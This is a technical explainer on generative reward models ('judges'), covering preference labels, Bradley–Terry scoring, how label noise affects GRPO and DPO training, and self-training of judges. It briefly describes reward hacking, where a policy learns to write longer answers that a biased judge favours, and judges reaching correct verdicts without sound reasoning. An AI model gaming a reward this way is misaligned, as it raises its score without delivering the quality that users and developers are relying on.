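# Generative reward models trained on the correctness of their judgments

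## What generative reward models are and what they are used for

A generative reward model is a language model that reads a request and one or more answers to it, writes an assessment, and ends with a verdict or a score. Developers use it in place of a human reader to rank candidate answers and to supply the reward for training another model. An older design, the scalar reward model, returns one number per answer and no text. Most generative reward models learn from datasets of comparisons, in which people or other models have recorded the better of two answers, and the training usually checks only whether the verdict matches the record. Below, "judge" is short for generative reward model, and "policy" means the model that learns from the judge's verdicts.

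### Why models learn from preferences

A computer can check some answers, for example by running a program against tests or comparing the result of a sum with the known solution. Many other answers are hard to check this way. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for an engaging story, where readers care about creativity, pace and plot, which no program can easily verify. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it effectively impossible to write down a formula for what readers want, but notes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Developers therefore ask people to compare answers, fit a reward model to the comparisons, and train the policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human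 feedback (RLHF).

Each data point is a preference pair, a prompt with two answers, A and B. Suppose the prompt is "In at most fifteen words, explain why leaves turn yellow in autumn." Answer A is "Trees break down green chlorophyll in autumn, revealing yellow pigments already in the leaf." Answer B is "As days shorten and nights grow cooler, trees stop replacing chlorophyll, the green pigment that captures sunlight; as it fades, yellow pigments called carotenoids, present all summer, become visible." B explains more, but it has 29 words. An annotator who takes the limit seriously picks A, and the dataset stores the letter A as the preference label.

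The label is relative. Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the other answer in the pair, so both can be correct or both can be wrong.

Annotators often record more than which answer they prefer. For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA's dataset of about 40,000 pairs, three to five annotators compared each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and each gave a reason in one or two sentences. Much of this detail is discarded before training. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to keep which answer was preferred and discard how strongly.

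### Scalar reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

To build a scalar reward model, developers usually take a language model and attach a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into one number. Call the numbers for the two answers $r_A$ and $r_B$. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, for ranking things from paired comparisons, converts them into a probability:

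$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% probability of winning. A lead of one point raises the probability to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. Training makes the labelled winners in the dataset as probable as possible by minimising the negative logarithm of each winner's probability. Suppose the model initially scores the short answer about leaves, which is the labelled winner, at 1.0 and the long one at 2.0. The formula then gives the short answer a probability of only 27%, and the loss is 1.31. The update raises the short answer's score and lowers the long one's. If the two scores were swapped, the loss would fall to 0.31.

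The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. A score of 4.5 is high or low only relative to another answer's score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that the absolute value of a reward has no probabilistic meaning of its own.

A single number also doesn't show why one answer beat the other. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave a public scalar model three short answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. The second wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement" and scored 4.47. The third repeated the error, added a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and scored 4.66. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these scores give the correct answer about a 50% chance of being preferred to the second,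 and the third a 54% chance of being preferred to the correct one. Liu and colleagues could compare the three texts, and they attributed the last result to length. A developer who saw only the score of 4.66, without the texts, could not tell whether the model had rewarded the extra clause, the vocabulary or the physics.

### Prompted judges and specialised judges

The simplest judge is a general-purpose language model with no extra training. A developer shows it the request and both answers and instructs it to compare them. This is known as LLM-as-a-judge. Lambert reprints the instructions from MT-Bench, a chat evaluation, and many later judges use the same wording or adapt it. The model must be impartial, consider factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and ignore the order and length of the answers. It must write a short explanation before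 giving its verdict (A, B or a tie) in a fixed format that a program can extract. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Zheng and colleagues that strong models used this way agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agree with each other.

The judge's whole output, the judgment, thus has two parts: a rationale and a verdict. A language model assigns probabilities to texts, so one can write the judge as a probability distribution over both parts, given the prompt and the answers. With $x$ for the prompt, $z$ for the rationale, $v$ for the verdict and $\theta$ for the model's weights:

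$$\pi_\theta(z, v \mid x, A, B) = \pi_\theta(z \mid x, A, B)\;\pi_\theta(v \mid x, A, B, z)$$

The judge samples a rationale, then samples a verdict based on it. Because both are sampled, the same judge can write a different rationale for the same pair on a second run, and sometimes reach the opposite verdict. Developers can make use of this variation by sampling many judgments and taking a majority vote. With 32 samples, Mahan and colleagues gained between 1.6 and 4.9 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the test. A judge can also produce a numerical score. *Reward Auditor* (2025) uses the log-probability that the model assigns to the letter "A" where the verdict belongs.

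The second factor lets the verdict depend on the rationale, but the formula does not guarantee that it will. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested judges on very long inputs and found judgments whose explanation contradicted the verdict.

A specialised judge is a prompted judge that has been fine-tuned on preference pairs. Mahan and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a version of the MT-Bench instructions, then trained the model on judgments it had generated itself. They give one example of what this training can change. A user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean, and one answer names two while the other names three. The prompted model chose the answer with three, repeatedly describing it as more detailed and more helpful. The fine-tuned model described the shorter answer as lacking detail, but cited the user's request for two species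 and chose it. The researchers picked this example, so it is weak evidence of how often training changes a judgment in this way.

*LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test set for legal questions, compares the three designs: general models with a prompt, fine-tuned generative models and fine-tuned scalar models. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) uses much the same division. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also describes hybrids of the generative and scalar designs, which write a critique and then output a scalar.

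### What developers use judges for

One use of generative reward models is ranking several answers to the same request, which is much harder than choosing between two. On the long inputs that Tang and colleagues assembled, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong commercial model of the time, ordered four answers correctly only 8.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for random ordering.

Often only the top-ranked answer matters. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and the reward model picks one to show the user. The gain comes entirely from this selection, since the model that writes the answers is not changed.

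For this report, the most important use of generative reward models is to supply the reward when a policy trains. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents handle private information, does this in two phases. In the first, a judge learns to predict human annotations. It writes a short line of reasoning, marks whether each of two answers leaks private information, and gives a preference score between −2 and +2. In the second, the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the judge compares every pair within the group to produce rewards. The number of comparisons grows quickly with the size of the group. A group of eight answers contains 28 pairs, while a scalar model would need eight scores.

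A wrong verdict also does more damage in training than in best-of-N sampling, where it leads to one bad answer. In training, it affects the policy's weights. If the judge's errors consistently favor, say, longer answers, the policy can learn to write longer answers whether or not readers want them. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure.

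Three training methods are common in this field, and developers use them on both policies and judges. Supervised fine-tuning makes a model more likely to reproduce examples of good outputs, token by token. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) takes pairs of outputs and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own outputs, a reward function scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a version common in work on judges, compares each output's score with the scores of other outputs for the same input.

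### How judges and scalar models compare on labelled pairs

The standard measure for both kinds of model is static accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the labels on a fixed set of pairs. Guessing gives 50%. Five sets come up again and again:

- RewardBench, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, introduced as the first of its kind, has nearly 3,000 prompts in chat, safety and reasoning, each with a verified better answer and a worse one.
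- RM-Bench, the source of the Schrödinger example, pairs answers that can differ by a single wrong word and varies their length and formatting, to find out whether style sways the model.
- JudgeBench pairs a correct response with an incorrect one on questions of general knowledge, logical reasoning, mathematics and coding.
- PPE, short for Preference Proxy Evaluations, comes from Frick and colleagues and covers both subjective preferences and objective correctness, a division that *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) borrows for its training data.
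- HelpSteer3 is the NVIDIA collection with the six-point preference scale and the short written reasons; researchers train judges on it and test them on its validation set.

By May 2025 the top models exceeded 95% on RewardBench, and Wang and colleagues considered it no longer relevant for the strongest ones. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a successor, RewardBench 2, on which models score about 20 points lower on average. Researchers still use the older benchmarks. For example, *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) compares judges on RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

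The clearest comparison of the designs is by Mahan and colleagues, who used the same 8-billion-parameter base for all their models and training pairs from mathematics, code and logic. On held-out pairs from that dataset, the scalar model scored about 94%, the best fine-tuned judge 90.2% and the prompted judge 68.8%. On the reasoning questions of RewardBench, which come from other sources, the fine-tuned judge scored 87.2%, the prompted judge 76.6%, and the scalar model did worse than guessing. Each judge's score is a majority vote over 32 samples, which raises it somewhat, but not nearly enough to explain the judges' lead over the scalar model on RewardBench.

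Other comparisons have been closer. Using the HelpSteer3 data, Wang and colleagues got at most 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench from scalar models, compared with 84.2% and 75.1% from judges without voting. This small lead is hard to interpret because the judges started from a different base model, which had already been trained to reason. Attempts to train judges from the scalar models' base had failed. Lambert still says in a September 2026 version of the textbook that judges tend to score below scalar models on such tests. There is no dispute that judges need more computation. Wang and colleagues put a single judgment at more than 100 times the computation of a scalar score, since a judge may write hundreds of tokens, while a scalar score takes only as much computation as one token.

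So a small gain in accuracy on familiar data would hardly justify the extra computation. Judges have two stronger advantages: they may handle unfamiliar tasks better, as in the experiment by Mahan and colleagues, and they give reasons a person can read. Those reasons are useful only if they are sound and the verdict depends on them, but the usual training signal, the correctness reward, checks neither. It is 1 if the verdict matches the preference label and 0 otherwise. *Judging the Justification* (2026) writes this reward as $\mathbf{1}[v = v^{\star}]$, where $v$ is the verdict and $v^{\star}$ is the label, and adds a separate score for the rationale because the correctness reward does not include it.

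In the autumn leaves example, one judge counts the words, finds that B breaks the limit, and picks A. Another picks A for its friendlier tone. Both earn a reward of 1 because the label checks only the verdict. In mathematics, a correct result is decent evidence of correct reasoning because a problem has many possible answers. But when there are only two possible verdicts, a judge can guess the label without a sound critique, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. *RightDiff* (2026) likewise cites recent studies in which accurate verdicts did not guarantee faithful evaluation. It is therefore unclear what this reward teaches a judge about judging.

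## Where the correct verdict comes from

The correctness reward trains a judge to reproduce preference labels, so what the judge learns depends on where the labels come from. An answer may be labeled as better because annotators preferred it, more people voted for it, its final result matches an answer key, a developer deliberately made the other answer worse, or a larger model chose it. The kinds of errors in the labels differ by source, although the reward is computed the same way in every case.

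### Annotators, votes and answer keys

In HelpSteer3, the correct verdict is the one that expert annotators reached after reading both answers. Many other datasets store only the letter of the preferred answer, but HelpSteer3 also includes the annotators' written reasons, which make the labels easier to check. For the pair about autumn leaves, a developer could find out whether the annotator had counted the words or just liked the shorter answer. Researchers have since used the written reasons in training too.

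PPE Preference takes its labels from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote. The set has about 10,200 pairs, with answers from 20 models in more than 121 languages, according to *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A verdict is correct if it picks the answer the visitor liked better. Visitors know what they wanted but may not notice a false statement.

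The votes in LitBench, a collection of stories from Reddit, are less direct. Each pair contains two stories written for the same prompt, and the one with more votes counts as better (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*). There may be no voter who read both. A story can also collect votes because its author posted it early, so the builders of LitBench filtered the pairs by vote margin, engagement, posting time and length. The filtering removes some of the effect of timing, but the label still measures popularity with Reddit readers.

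An answer key determines which of two answers is better without relying on taste. In a pair built from MATH, a set of competition problems, the better answer is the one whose final result matches the key. The key covers only the result, so a muddled derivation that reaches the right number counts as better than a careful one with a mistake in the last line.

The comparison with the key can also fail. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined maths answers that earlier researchers had collected as examples of wrong answers. Of 20 drawn at random, 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases the checking program didn't recognise the right answer in a different format. They then checked the whole set with GPT-5 Pro, a second GPT-5 check and manual inspection of samples,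 and removed 16.4% of it. These answers came from a different problem set than MATH, so the rate may not carry over, but the same errors can happen there. If a right answer marked wrong becomes the rejected answer in a preference pair, both answers are right, and the judge is rewarded for finding a difference in correctness that doesn't exist.

### Pairs that developers construct

Whitehouse and colleagues trained their judge, J1, without human comparisons. They reused 22,000 pairs from an earlier judge, EvalPlanner. Of these, 17,000 were based on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and 5,000 were based on MATH.

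For a WildChat pair, a language model first rewrites the user's instruction into a distorted version, then answers that version to produce the worse answer in the pair. For example, a user might ask for an explanation, in at most fifteen words, of why leaves turn yellow in autumn. The distorted version might ask why trees lose their leaves, and the model might answer, "Trees shed leaves in autumn to save water and energy through the cold months." This is true, clear and within the limit, but it answers the wrong question. The developer knows this answer should lose because it was written for the distorted instruction, so nobody has to compare the two.

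A judge trained on such pairs can learn to check whether an answer addresses the request, which is only a small part of quality. If both answers are equally accurate and well written, the judge learns nothing about accuracy or writing from the pair. It may not even need to understand the request, since it could look for the answer that repeats more words from the instruction (only one of the two mentions yellow). It might not need to read the instruction at all. If the distorted instructions tend to be vaguer, the answers to them may be shorter or more generic, and the judge could recognise the loser from that alone. Developers can test for this by hiding the instruction and checking whether the judge is still right more than 50% of the time.

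To build a MATH pair, a model attempts the problem several times, and a solution whose final result doesn't match the answer key becomes the worse answer. A judge can earn the reward by solving the problem itself and comparing final results, without checking the steps of either solution. Whitehouse and colleagues found that J1 writes its own reference answers and compares the candidates against them. This is a sensible way to grade maths, but a request for a story has no reference result. Wrong solutions may also ramble or stop early more often than right ones, and training would reward a judge for relying on these signs.

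J1's test results hint at how far the training carried over. The 70-billion-parameter version gained 7.2 points over its starting model on PPE Correctness, where answer keys and tests determine the correct verdict, but only 0.4 on the Chatbot Arena votes. That would be consistent with a judge that had learned little beyond checking results. However, the 8-billion-parameter version, trained on the same pairs, gained 4.5 and 3.9 points, so the larger model's uneven gains may have more to do with what it could already do.

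### Labels from a stronger model

Raychev and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 LitBench pairs and had it relabel about 22,000 others, which they used to train smaller judges. For those judges, a verdict is correct if it matches the large model's choice. This is convenient because the large model can label any new pair, including stories that no Reddit reader has seen. On held-out pairs, it agreed with Reddit users' votes 79% of the time, and the smaller judges learn its choices even where they differ from the votes.

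Labels from a model may also be easier to predict than labels from people, so a high score against a model's labels may partly reflect the easier target. On the same 1,000 story pairs, a 4-billion-parameter judge matched 83.2% of the large model's labels, while the large model had matched 79% of the human votes. The two models had different training, so this isn't a clean comparison.

### What random label errors do to training

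Suppose each label names the wrong answer with probability $e$, whatever the pair contains, and the judge picks the truly better answer with probability $a$. The judge earns a reward of 1 in two cases: when its verdict and the label are both right, and when both are wrong. Its average reward is therefore

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = (1-2e)\,a + e$$

When a quarter of the training labels are wrong at random ($e = 0.25$), a perfect judge gets an average reward of 0.75 and a guessing judge gets 0.5. Raising the judge's true accuracy from 70% to 80% raises its average reward only from 0.60 to 0.65. The same formula applies to test sets, so a perfect judge has an expected static accuracy of 75% if a quarter of the test labels are wrong at random.

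The effect on GRPO follows from the way it scores outputs. GRPO samples a group of judgments on one pair, subtracts the group's mean reward $m$ from each reward $r_i$, and divides by the group's standard deviation $s$. The result, $A_i = (r_i - m)/s$, is the advantage of judgment $i$, and the update makes judgments with a positive advantage more likely. All the judgments in the group face the same label. If that label is wrong, each reward turns from $r_i$ into $1 - r_i$, the mean turns into $1 - m$, and the standard deviation stays the same:

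$$A_i^{\text{flipped}} = \frac{(1-r_i)-(1-m)}{s} = -A_i$$

So one wrong label reverses the sign of every advantage in the group. Averaging over right and wrong labels gives

$$(1-e)\,A_i + e\,(-A_i) = (1-2e)\,A_i$$

Say the judge writes eight judgments and six of them pick the better answer. With the right label, those six have an advantage of +0.58 each and the other two have −1.73 each. With the wrong label, the signs reverse. If a quarter of the labels are wrong ($e = 0.25$), the average advantages are +0.29 and −0.87, half of what clean labels would give.

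When a fraction $e = 0.25$ of the labels are wrong, the average update is half as large as with clean labels, but each individual update is still full size. Three out of four move the model in the right direction, and the fourth moves it in the wrong direction, which cancels some of the progress and makes the total more erratic. To get the same signal-to-noise ratio as with clean labels, a developer needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs, or four times as many in this case.

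Researchers disagree about whether random errors only slow training or also lower the final accuracy. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed GRPO on policies whose answers a faulty checker grades. In their model, the outcome depends on one minus the sum of the checker's two error rates, which equals $1-2e$ when both rates are $e$. Training reaches the same end point as long as this quantity is positive, stalls when it is zero, and makes the policy worse when it is negative. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks showed the same reversal at zero. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) derived a strictly lower end point when the checker makes errors. The results probably differ because El Mansouri and colleagues include a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, which the main analysis in *Rate or Fate?*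 leaves out. Errors weaken the reward signal, so it moves the model less far against the same penalty. Random errors may therefore lower the final accuracy of a judge trained with such a penalty, as well as slow its training.

If a developer knows $e$, the loss can be corrected on paper. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the version for DPO, with $L$ for the loss under the recorded label and $L'$ for the loss under the opposite label:

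$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,L - e\,L'}{1-2e}$$

At $e = 0.25$ this is $1.5L - 0.5L'$, which on average equals the loss on clean labels. At $e = 0.5$ the denominator is zero and the labels carry no information. For the group advantages above, the equivalent correction is to divide by $1-2e$. If every pair has the same error rate, this is the same as raising the learning rate, and it scales up the updates from wrong labels along with those from correct ones. Correction helps more when some pairs are noisier than others and the developer can tell which.

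### Errors with a pattern

Real errors tend to depend on the content of the pair. For example, annotators who favor long answers might mislabel 80% of the pairs in which a short answer is better than a long one, but only 10% of the others. If the first group makes up 10% of all pairs, the overall error rate is only 17%. But within that group, $1-2e$ is −0.6, so training teaches the judge to choose the longer answer. Collecting more labels from the same annotators reinforces this bias, and a judge that adopts it receives more reward than one that doesn't.

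*RE-PO* (2025) proposes a way to give doubtful labels less weight, and it includes a label that looks like this kind of mistake. The prompt asked for a topic category and allowed only a single integer between 1 and 14. The answer marked as better began with the right number, 13, but continued with a long series of other problems and solutions, many of them wrong. The method gave this label a confidence of about 0.037. A preference for length would produce labels like this, though one example can't show that length was the reason. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests random flips and length-dependent flips separately when training policies, which is a better check than testing random flips alone.

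A model learns errors especially easily when it already tends to make them. Zhu and Kang used GRPO to train a maths model on wrong answers it had generated itself. The policy received a 149% higher average reward on this data, but its final accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower than that of a policy trained on correct answers. A judge trained on labels from a closely related model could have the same problem, since the two may make the same mistakes.

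### When people disagree

Some pairs of answers have no single right label. In *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), one example is a request to reschedule something to 10 AM. One answer keeps that time and the other changes it to 2 PM, so annotators have little to disagree about. In another example, one answer offers practical help and the other offers sympathy. The researchers treat the practical answer as the true preference and a vote for the sympathetic one as noise, even though that vote is not a mistake for an annotator who values sympathy more.

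*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of annotation: those that reflect a stable preference, those that reflect a weak preference shaped by how the task was presented, and those that reflect no preference. A developer who sees only the letter A can't tell which kind it is. Adding annotators doesn't solve this problem. Suppose 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B. The majority of five annotators picks A about 68% of the time, and the majority of a much larger panel picks A almost every time. The label becomes more stable, but it doesn't show that 40% of people prefer B.

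The correctness reward makes this worse by favoring a judge that always picks the majority's answer, even on a question that divides people. If 60% of this group prefers A and each label comes from one person drawn from it, a judge that always picks A gets an average reward of 0.60, while a judge that picks A 60% of the time gets only 0.52. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't have this effect. A scalar model trained with it on the same labels has the lowest loss when it gives A a 60% chance of winning, so the small gap between its scores reflects the split.

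### How noisy the public datasets are

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated the share of doubtful labels in five public datasets:

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Samples | Flagged as doubtful |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
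| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The figures come from Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a model's predictions contradict it. Nobody checked the flagged labels by hand. The program can flag difficult pairs and minority opinions as well as real mistakes, and it can't detect a bias that the model shares with the annotators. The two highest figures, for HH-RLHF and SHP, need particular caution. The study works with ratings of individual answers, while these datasets record comparisons, in which a good answer can lose to a better one. Treating the loser as a bad answer could produce many false alarms. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%. Four of the five estimates lie outside that range, and the one for UltraFeedback is only just inside it.

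Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, tested how much label errors harm a reward model. They replaced some of the labels in HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, with random values and trained an 8-billion-parameter scalar model on the result. The model scored 84.3% on RewardBench with the original labels, 80.4% with 25% of them replaced, 75.7% with half replaced, 72.2% with three quarters replaced, and 53.2% with all of them replaced. Only some of the replaced labels were reversed, because the scale runs from −3 to +3 and a random value falls on the wrong side of zero in three cases out of seven. Replacing half the labels therefore reverses about 21% of them. With half the labels replaced, accuracy on safety questions fell by only 2 points, while accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 80.4% to 61.9%.

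The same experiment included what the researchers call systematic noise, which moved each label one step up or down the scale. The scalar model still scored at least 80.8%. This noise could turn a slight preference into a tie, but it never made the worse answer the winner, so the result doesn't show that the model can handle labels from annotators who reliably favor longer answers.

None of these experiments produced equivalent figures for generative judges. The nearest substitute is policy training with GRPO, where Zhu and Kang found that accuracy fell by 1.5% when 10% of the maths annotations were wrong and by 9.8% when all of them were. The same error rate could reduce a judge's accuracy more. When a maths key is wrong, most of the sampled answers probably don't match it, and if none matches, GRPO makes no update. But a judge has only two possible verdicts, so a reversed preference label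 always rewards the wrong one.

### Filtering and small clean subsets

One remedy is to drop suspicious labels before or during training. Alongside their noise estimates, Pan and colleagues propose a method that compares each label with the model's predictions for similar answers and drops the labels that fit worst. They tested it by flipping labels in the three datasets with low noise estimates. The share of variation in the clean test labels that the model could explain rose from 8.7% to 30.8% on HelpSteer and from 39.5% to 46.1% on UltraFeedback. The models were scalar reward models, built as small networks on top of a frozen language model.

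Filtering relies on good labels matching their neighbours. If annotators consistently prefer long answers, the biased labels match one another and the filter keeps them. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness for noise that mimics a real pattern. Filtering can also remove useful labels. A label that differs from the model's prediction may be an error, but it may also reflect the preference of a minority of readers or belong to a kind of pair that the model still has to learn.

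CleanRM sets aside 5% of the training data as trusted labels and uses them to estimate how likely each sample's label is to be wrong. It then corrects the loss with those estimates, much as robust DPO does with a single error rate. On HelpSteer, again with scalar models and artificial errors, CleanRM explained 34.3% of the variation, compared with 28.6% for the filtering method. A version with one error rate for all samples explained 10.0%, so most of the benefit came from estimating errors for each sample. The trusted labels in this test were the dataset's original ones. In practice, someone has to check that such labels are right, and if the experts who do so share the annotators' preference for long responses, the correction will preserve it. Pan and colleagues also leave for later work the extension to preference pairs, the format in which most judges train.

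*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) applies a similar approach to DPO-style training of policies, using a learned model of which labels are likely to be reversed, and reports better results than standard DPO at every flip rate tested. The evidence for GRPO is mixed. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated how often a reward model errs, corrected for it, and gained up to 6.7 points on maths. But when Zhu and Kang made half the annotations wrong, five modified versions of GRPO did about as well as the basic one, and all ended more than 3% below the result of training on clean data. One of the five corrects for random errors, but Zhu and Kang argue that real errors depend on the question and are hard to predict.

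Fixing the data by hand did help in their study. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and had one researcher correct each example and another verify the correction. They found errors in 372 of the 600. Across five models, accuracy was 5% to 12% lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones.

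## Supervised and preference training on sampled judgments

A preference label indicates which response a judge should prefer but provides no rationale to imitate. Some training methods therefore use the label alone. Others have a model write judgments and use the label to choose among them, or show a model the label and ask it to explain the preference. Most of these methods date from 2024, before many developers turned to reinforcement learning.

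### Fine-tuning on the verdict alone

The simplest method skips the rationale. The developer shows the model the prompt and both answers, and supervised fine-tuning makes the labelled letter more probable as the next token. With $v^{\star}$ for the label, the loss is

$$L_{\text{verdict}} = -\log \pi_\theta(v^{\star} \mid x, A, B)$$

The pair about autumn leaves has the label A. A model that gives the letter A a probability of 75% has a loss of 0.29, and raising the probability to 90% lowers the loss to 0.11. Like the Bradley–Terry loss, this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the split among readers.

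In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) used this method to check one maths solution at a time. The model reads a problem, a proposed solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and its probability of "Yes" is the score. Because the training is ordinary next-token prediction, they could mix correct solutions into the same run and train the model to solve problems as well as check them.

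They also trained a version that writes out a check of each step before it answers. In one example, a man cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10 and to two other services that cost $10 each, with 20% off for bundling those two. The proposed solution treated $10 as the price of both bundled services together, so it priced the bundle at $8 and concluded that he saves $42. A scalar model scored this solution 0.999. The generative verifier calculated that the bundle costs $16 and scored the solution 0.0015. When the verifier picked the best of several solutions to grade-school problems, the share of problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%, with each solution's score averaged over 32 written checks. These problems all have answer keys, so the result is little evidence of how well the verifier would judge stories or advice.

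### Sampling judgments and keeping the correct ones

To train a judge that writes rationales, developers need rationales to train on. In the self-training loop, the judge supplies its own. The idea comes from STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, a method that Zelikman and colleagues proposed in 2022 for improving models' reasoning. Applied to judges, it has four steps:

1. The current judge writes one or more judgments for each labelled pair.
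2. The developer discards every judgment whose verdict differs from the label.
3. Supervised fine-tuning trains the judge on what remains, rationale and verdict together.
4. The new judge writes the next batch of judgments, and the process repeats.

For a judgment that survives step 2, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(z \mid x, A, B) \;-\; \log \pi_\theta(v^{\star} \mid x, A, B, z)$$

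The first term trains the judge to write the rationale, and the second trains it to end with the labelled verdict. A rationale usually has hundreds of tokens and a verdict only a few, so nearly all of the text the judge imitates was never checked directly against the label.

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, ran the loop on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model without any human labels. They took 20,582 prompts from WildChat and made the worse answers by distorting the instructions, the same method that later supplied most of J1's pairs. For each pair they sampled 15 judgments and kept one of the correct ones at random, dropping the pair if none was correct. Keeping one per pair gives easy and hard pairs equal weight. If they had kept every correct judgment, an easy pair could have added 15 examples and a hard pair perhaps only one. Each round of fine-tuning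 started again from the original Llama model.

The judge's RewardBench score rose from 75.4% to 83.9% after one round and 88.3% after five. The same base model scored 85.6% when Wang and colleagues trained it in a similar way on human labels from HelpSteer2. The 88.3% score was a strong result in 2024 for a judge that had seen no human preferences. However, the first round, which produced the largest gain, used judgments from a different model, Mixtral, so that gain wasn't purely self-taught. Agreement with human votes on MT-Bench also rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. The judge may have learned mainly to spot answers that miss the instruction.

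### Preferring correct judgments to incorrect ones

Filtering throws away the wrong judgments, although they show what the judge should stop writing. DPO uses both kinds. To train a judge, developers put judgments in the place of answers: a correct judgment $(z^+, v^+)$ is preferred to an incorrect judgment $(z^-, v^-)$ on the same pair. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be a frozen copy of the judge from before the update, and let $\beta$ set how quickly the loss responds to changes from that copy. For each judgment, define

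$$\Delta(z, v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z, v \mid x, A, B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z, v \mid x, A, B)}$$

The loss is then

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \text{sigmoid}\big(\beta\,\Delta(z^+, v^+) - \beta\,\Delta(z^-, v^-)\big)$$

At the start, the judge and its frozen copy are identical, so both values of $\Delta$ are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the correct judgment twice as probable as before and the incorrect one half as probable. With $\beta = 1$, the loss falls to 0.22. But the loss also falls to 0.22 if the correct judgment becomes half as probable and the incorrect one an eighth as probable, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two values of $\Delta$. Some developers therefore add the supervised loss on the correct judgment, which discourages the judge from making that judgment less probable.

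DPO also treats each judgment as a whole. Because a judgment factorises into a rationale and a verdict, $\Delta(z, v)$ is the sum of a rationale term and a verdict term, and the loss does not identify which part was wrong. If a judge correctly counts 29 words in answer B and then picks B anyway, DPO makes both the accurate count and the wrong verdict less likely.

### Eight judgments on one pair

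Suppose the judge writes eight judgments on the autumn leaves pair. Six pick A, which matches the label, and two pick B. The table shows how each method uses these judgments, and what happens when all eight agree.

| Method | Six correct, two wrong | All eight correct | All eight wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict-token fine-tuning | Trains on the letter A; needs no samples | Same | Same |
| Filtering, keeping all correct judgments | Keeps six, discards two | Keeps eight | Drops the pair |
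| Filtering, keeping one | Keeps one of the six, discards seven | Keeps one | Drops the pair |
| DPO | Can form 12 combinations of a correct and a wrong judgment | Forms none | Forms none |

The 12 combinations overlap heavily because each wrong judgment appears in six of them. A developer who uses each judgment at most once gets two combinations.

When all eight are correct, filtering still has text to train on, but the judge learns little about this pair because it already gets it right. DPO has nothing to contrast. When all eight are wrong, neither method can learn from the pair, although these are the pairs on which the judge most needs help. If each judgment is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that eight samples include both kinds is

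$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

This is 90% when $p$ is 0.75, but only 34% when $p$ is 0.95 or 0.05. DPO on sampled judgments therefore trains mostly on pairs where the judge's verdict varies between samples, and it runs out of training data as the judge becomes consistent.

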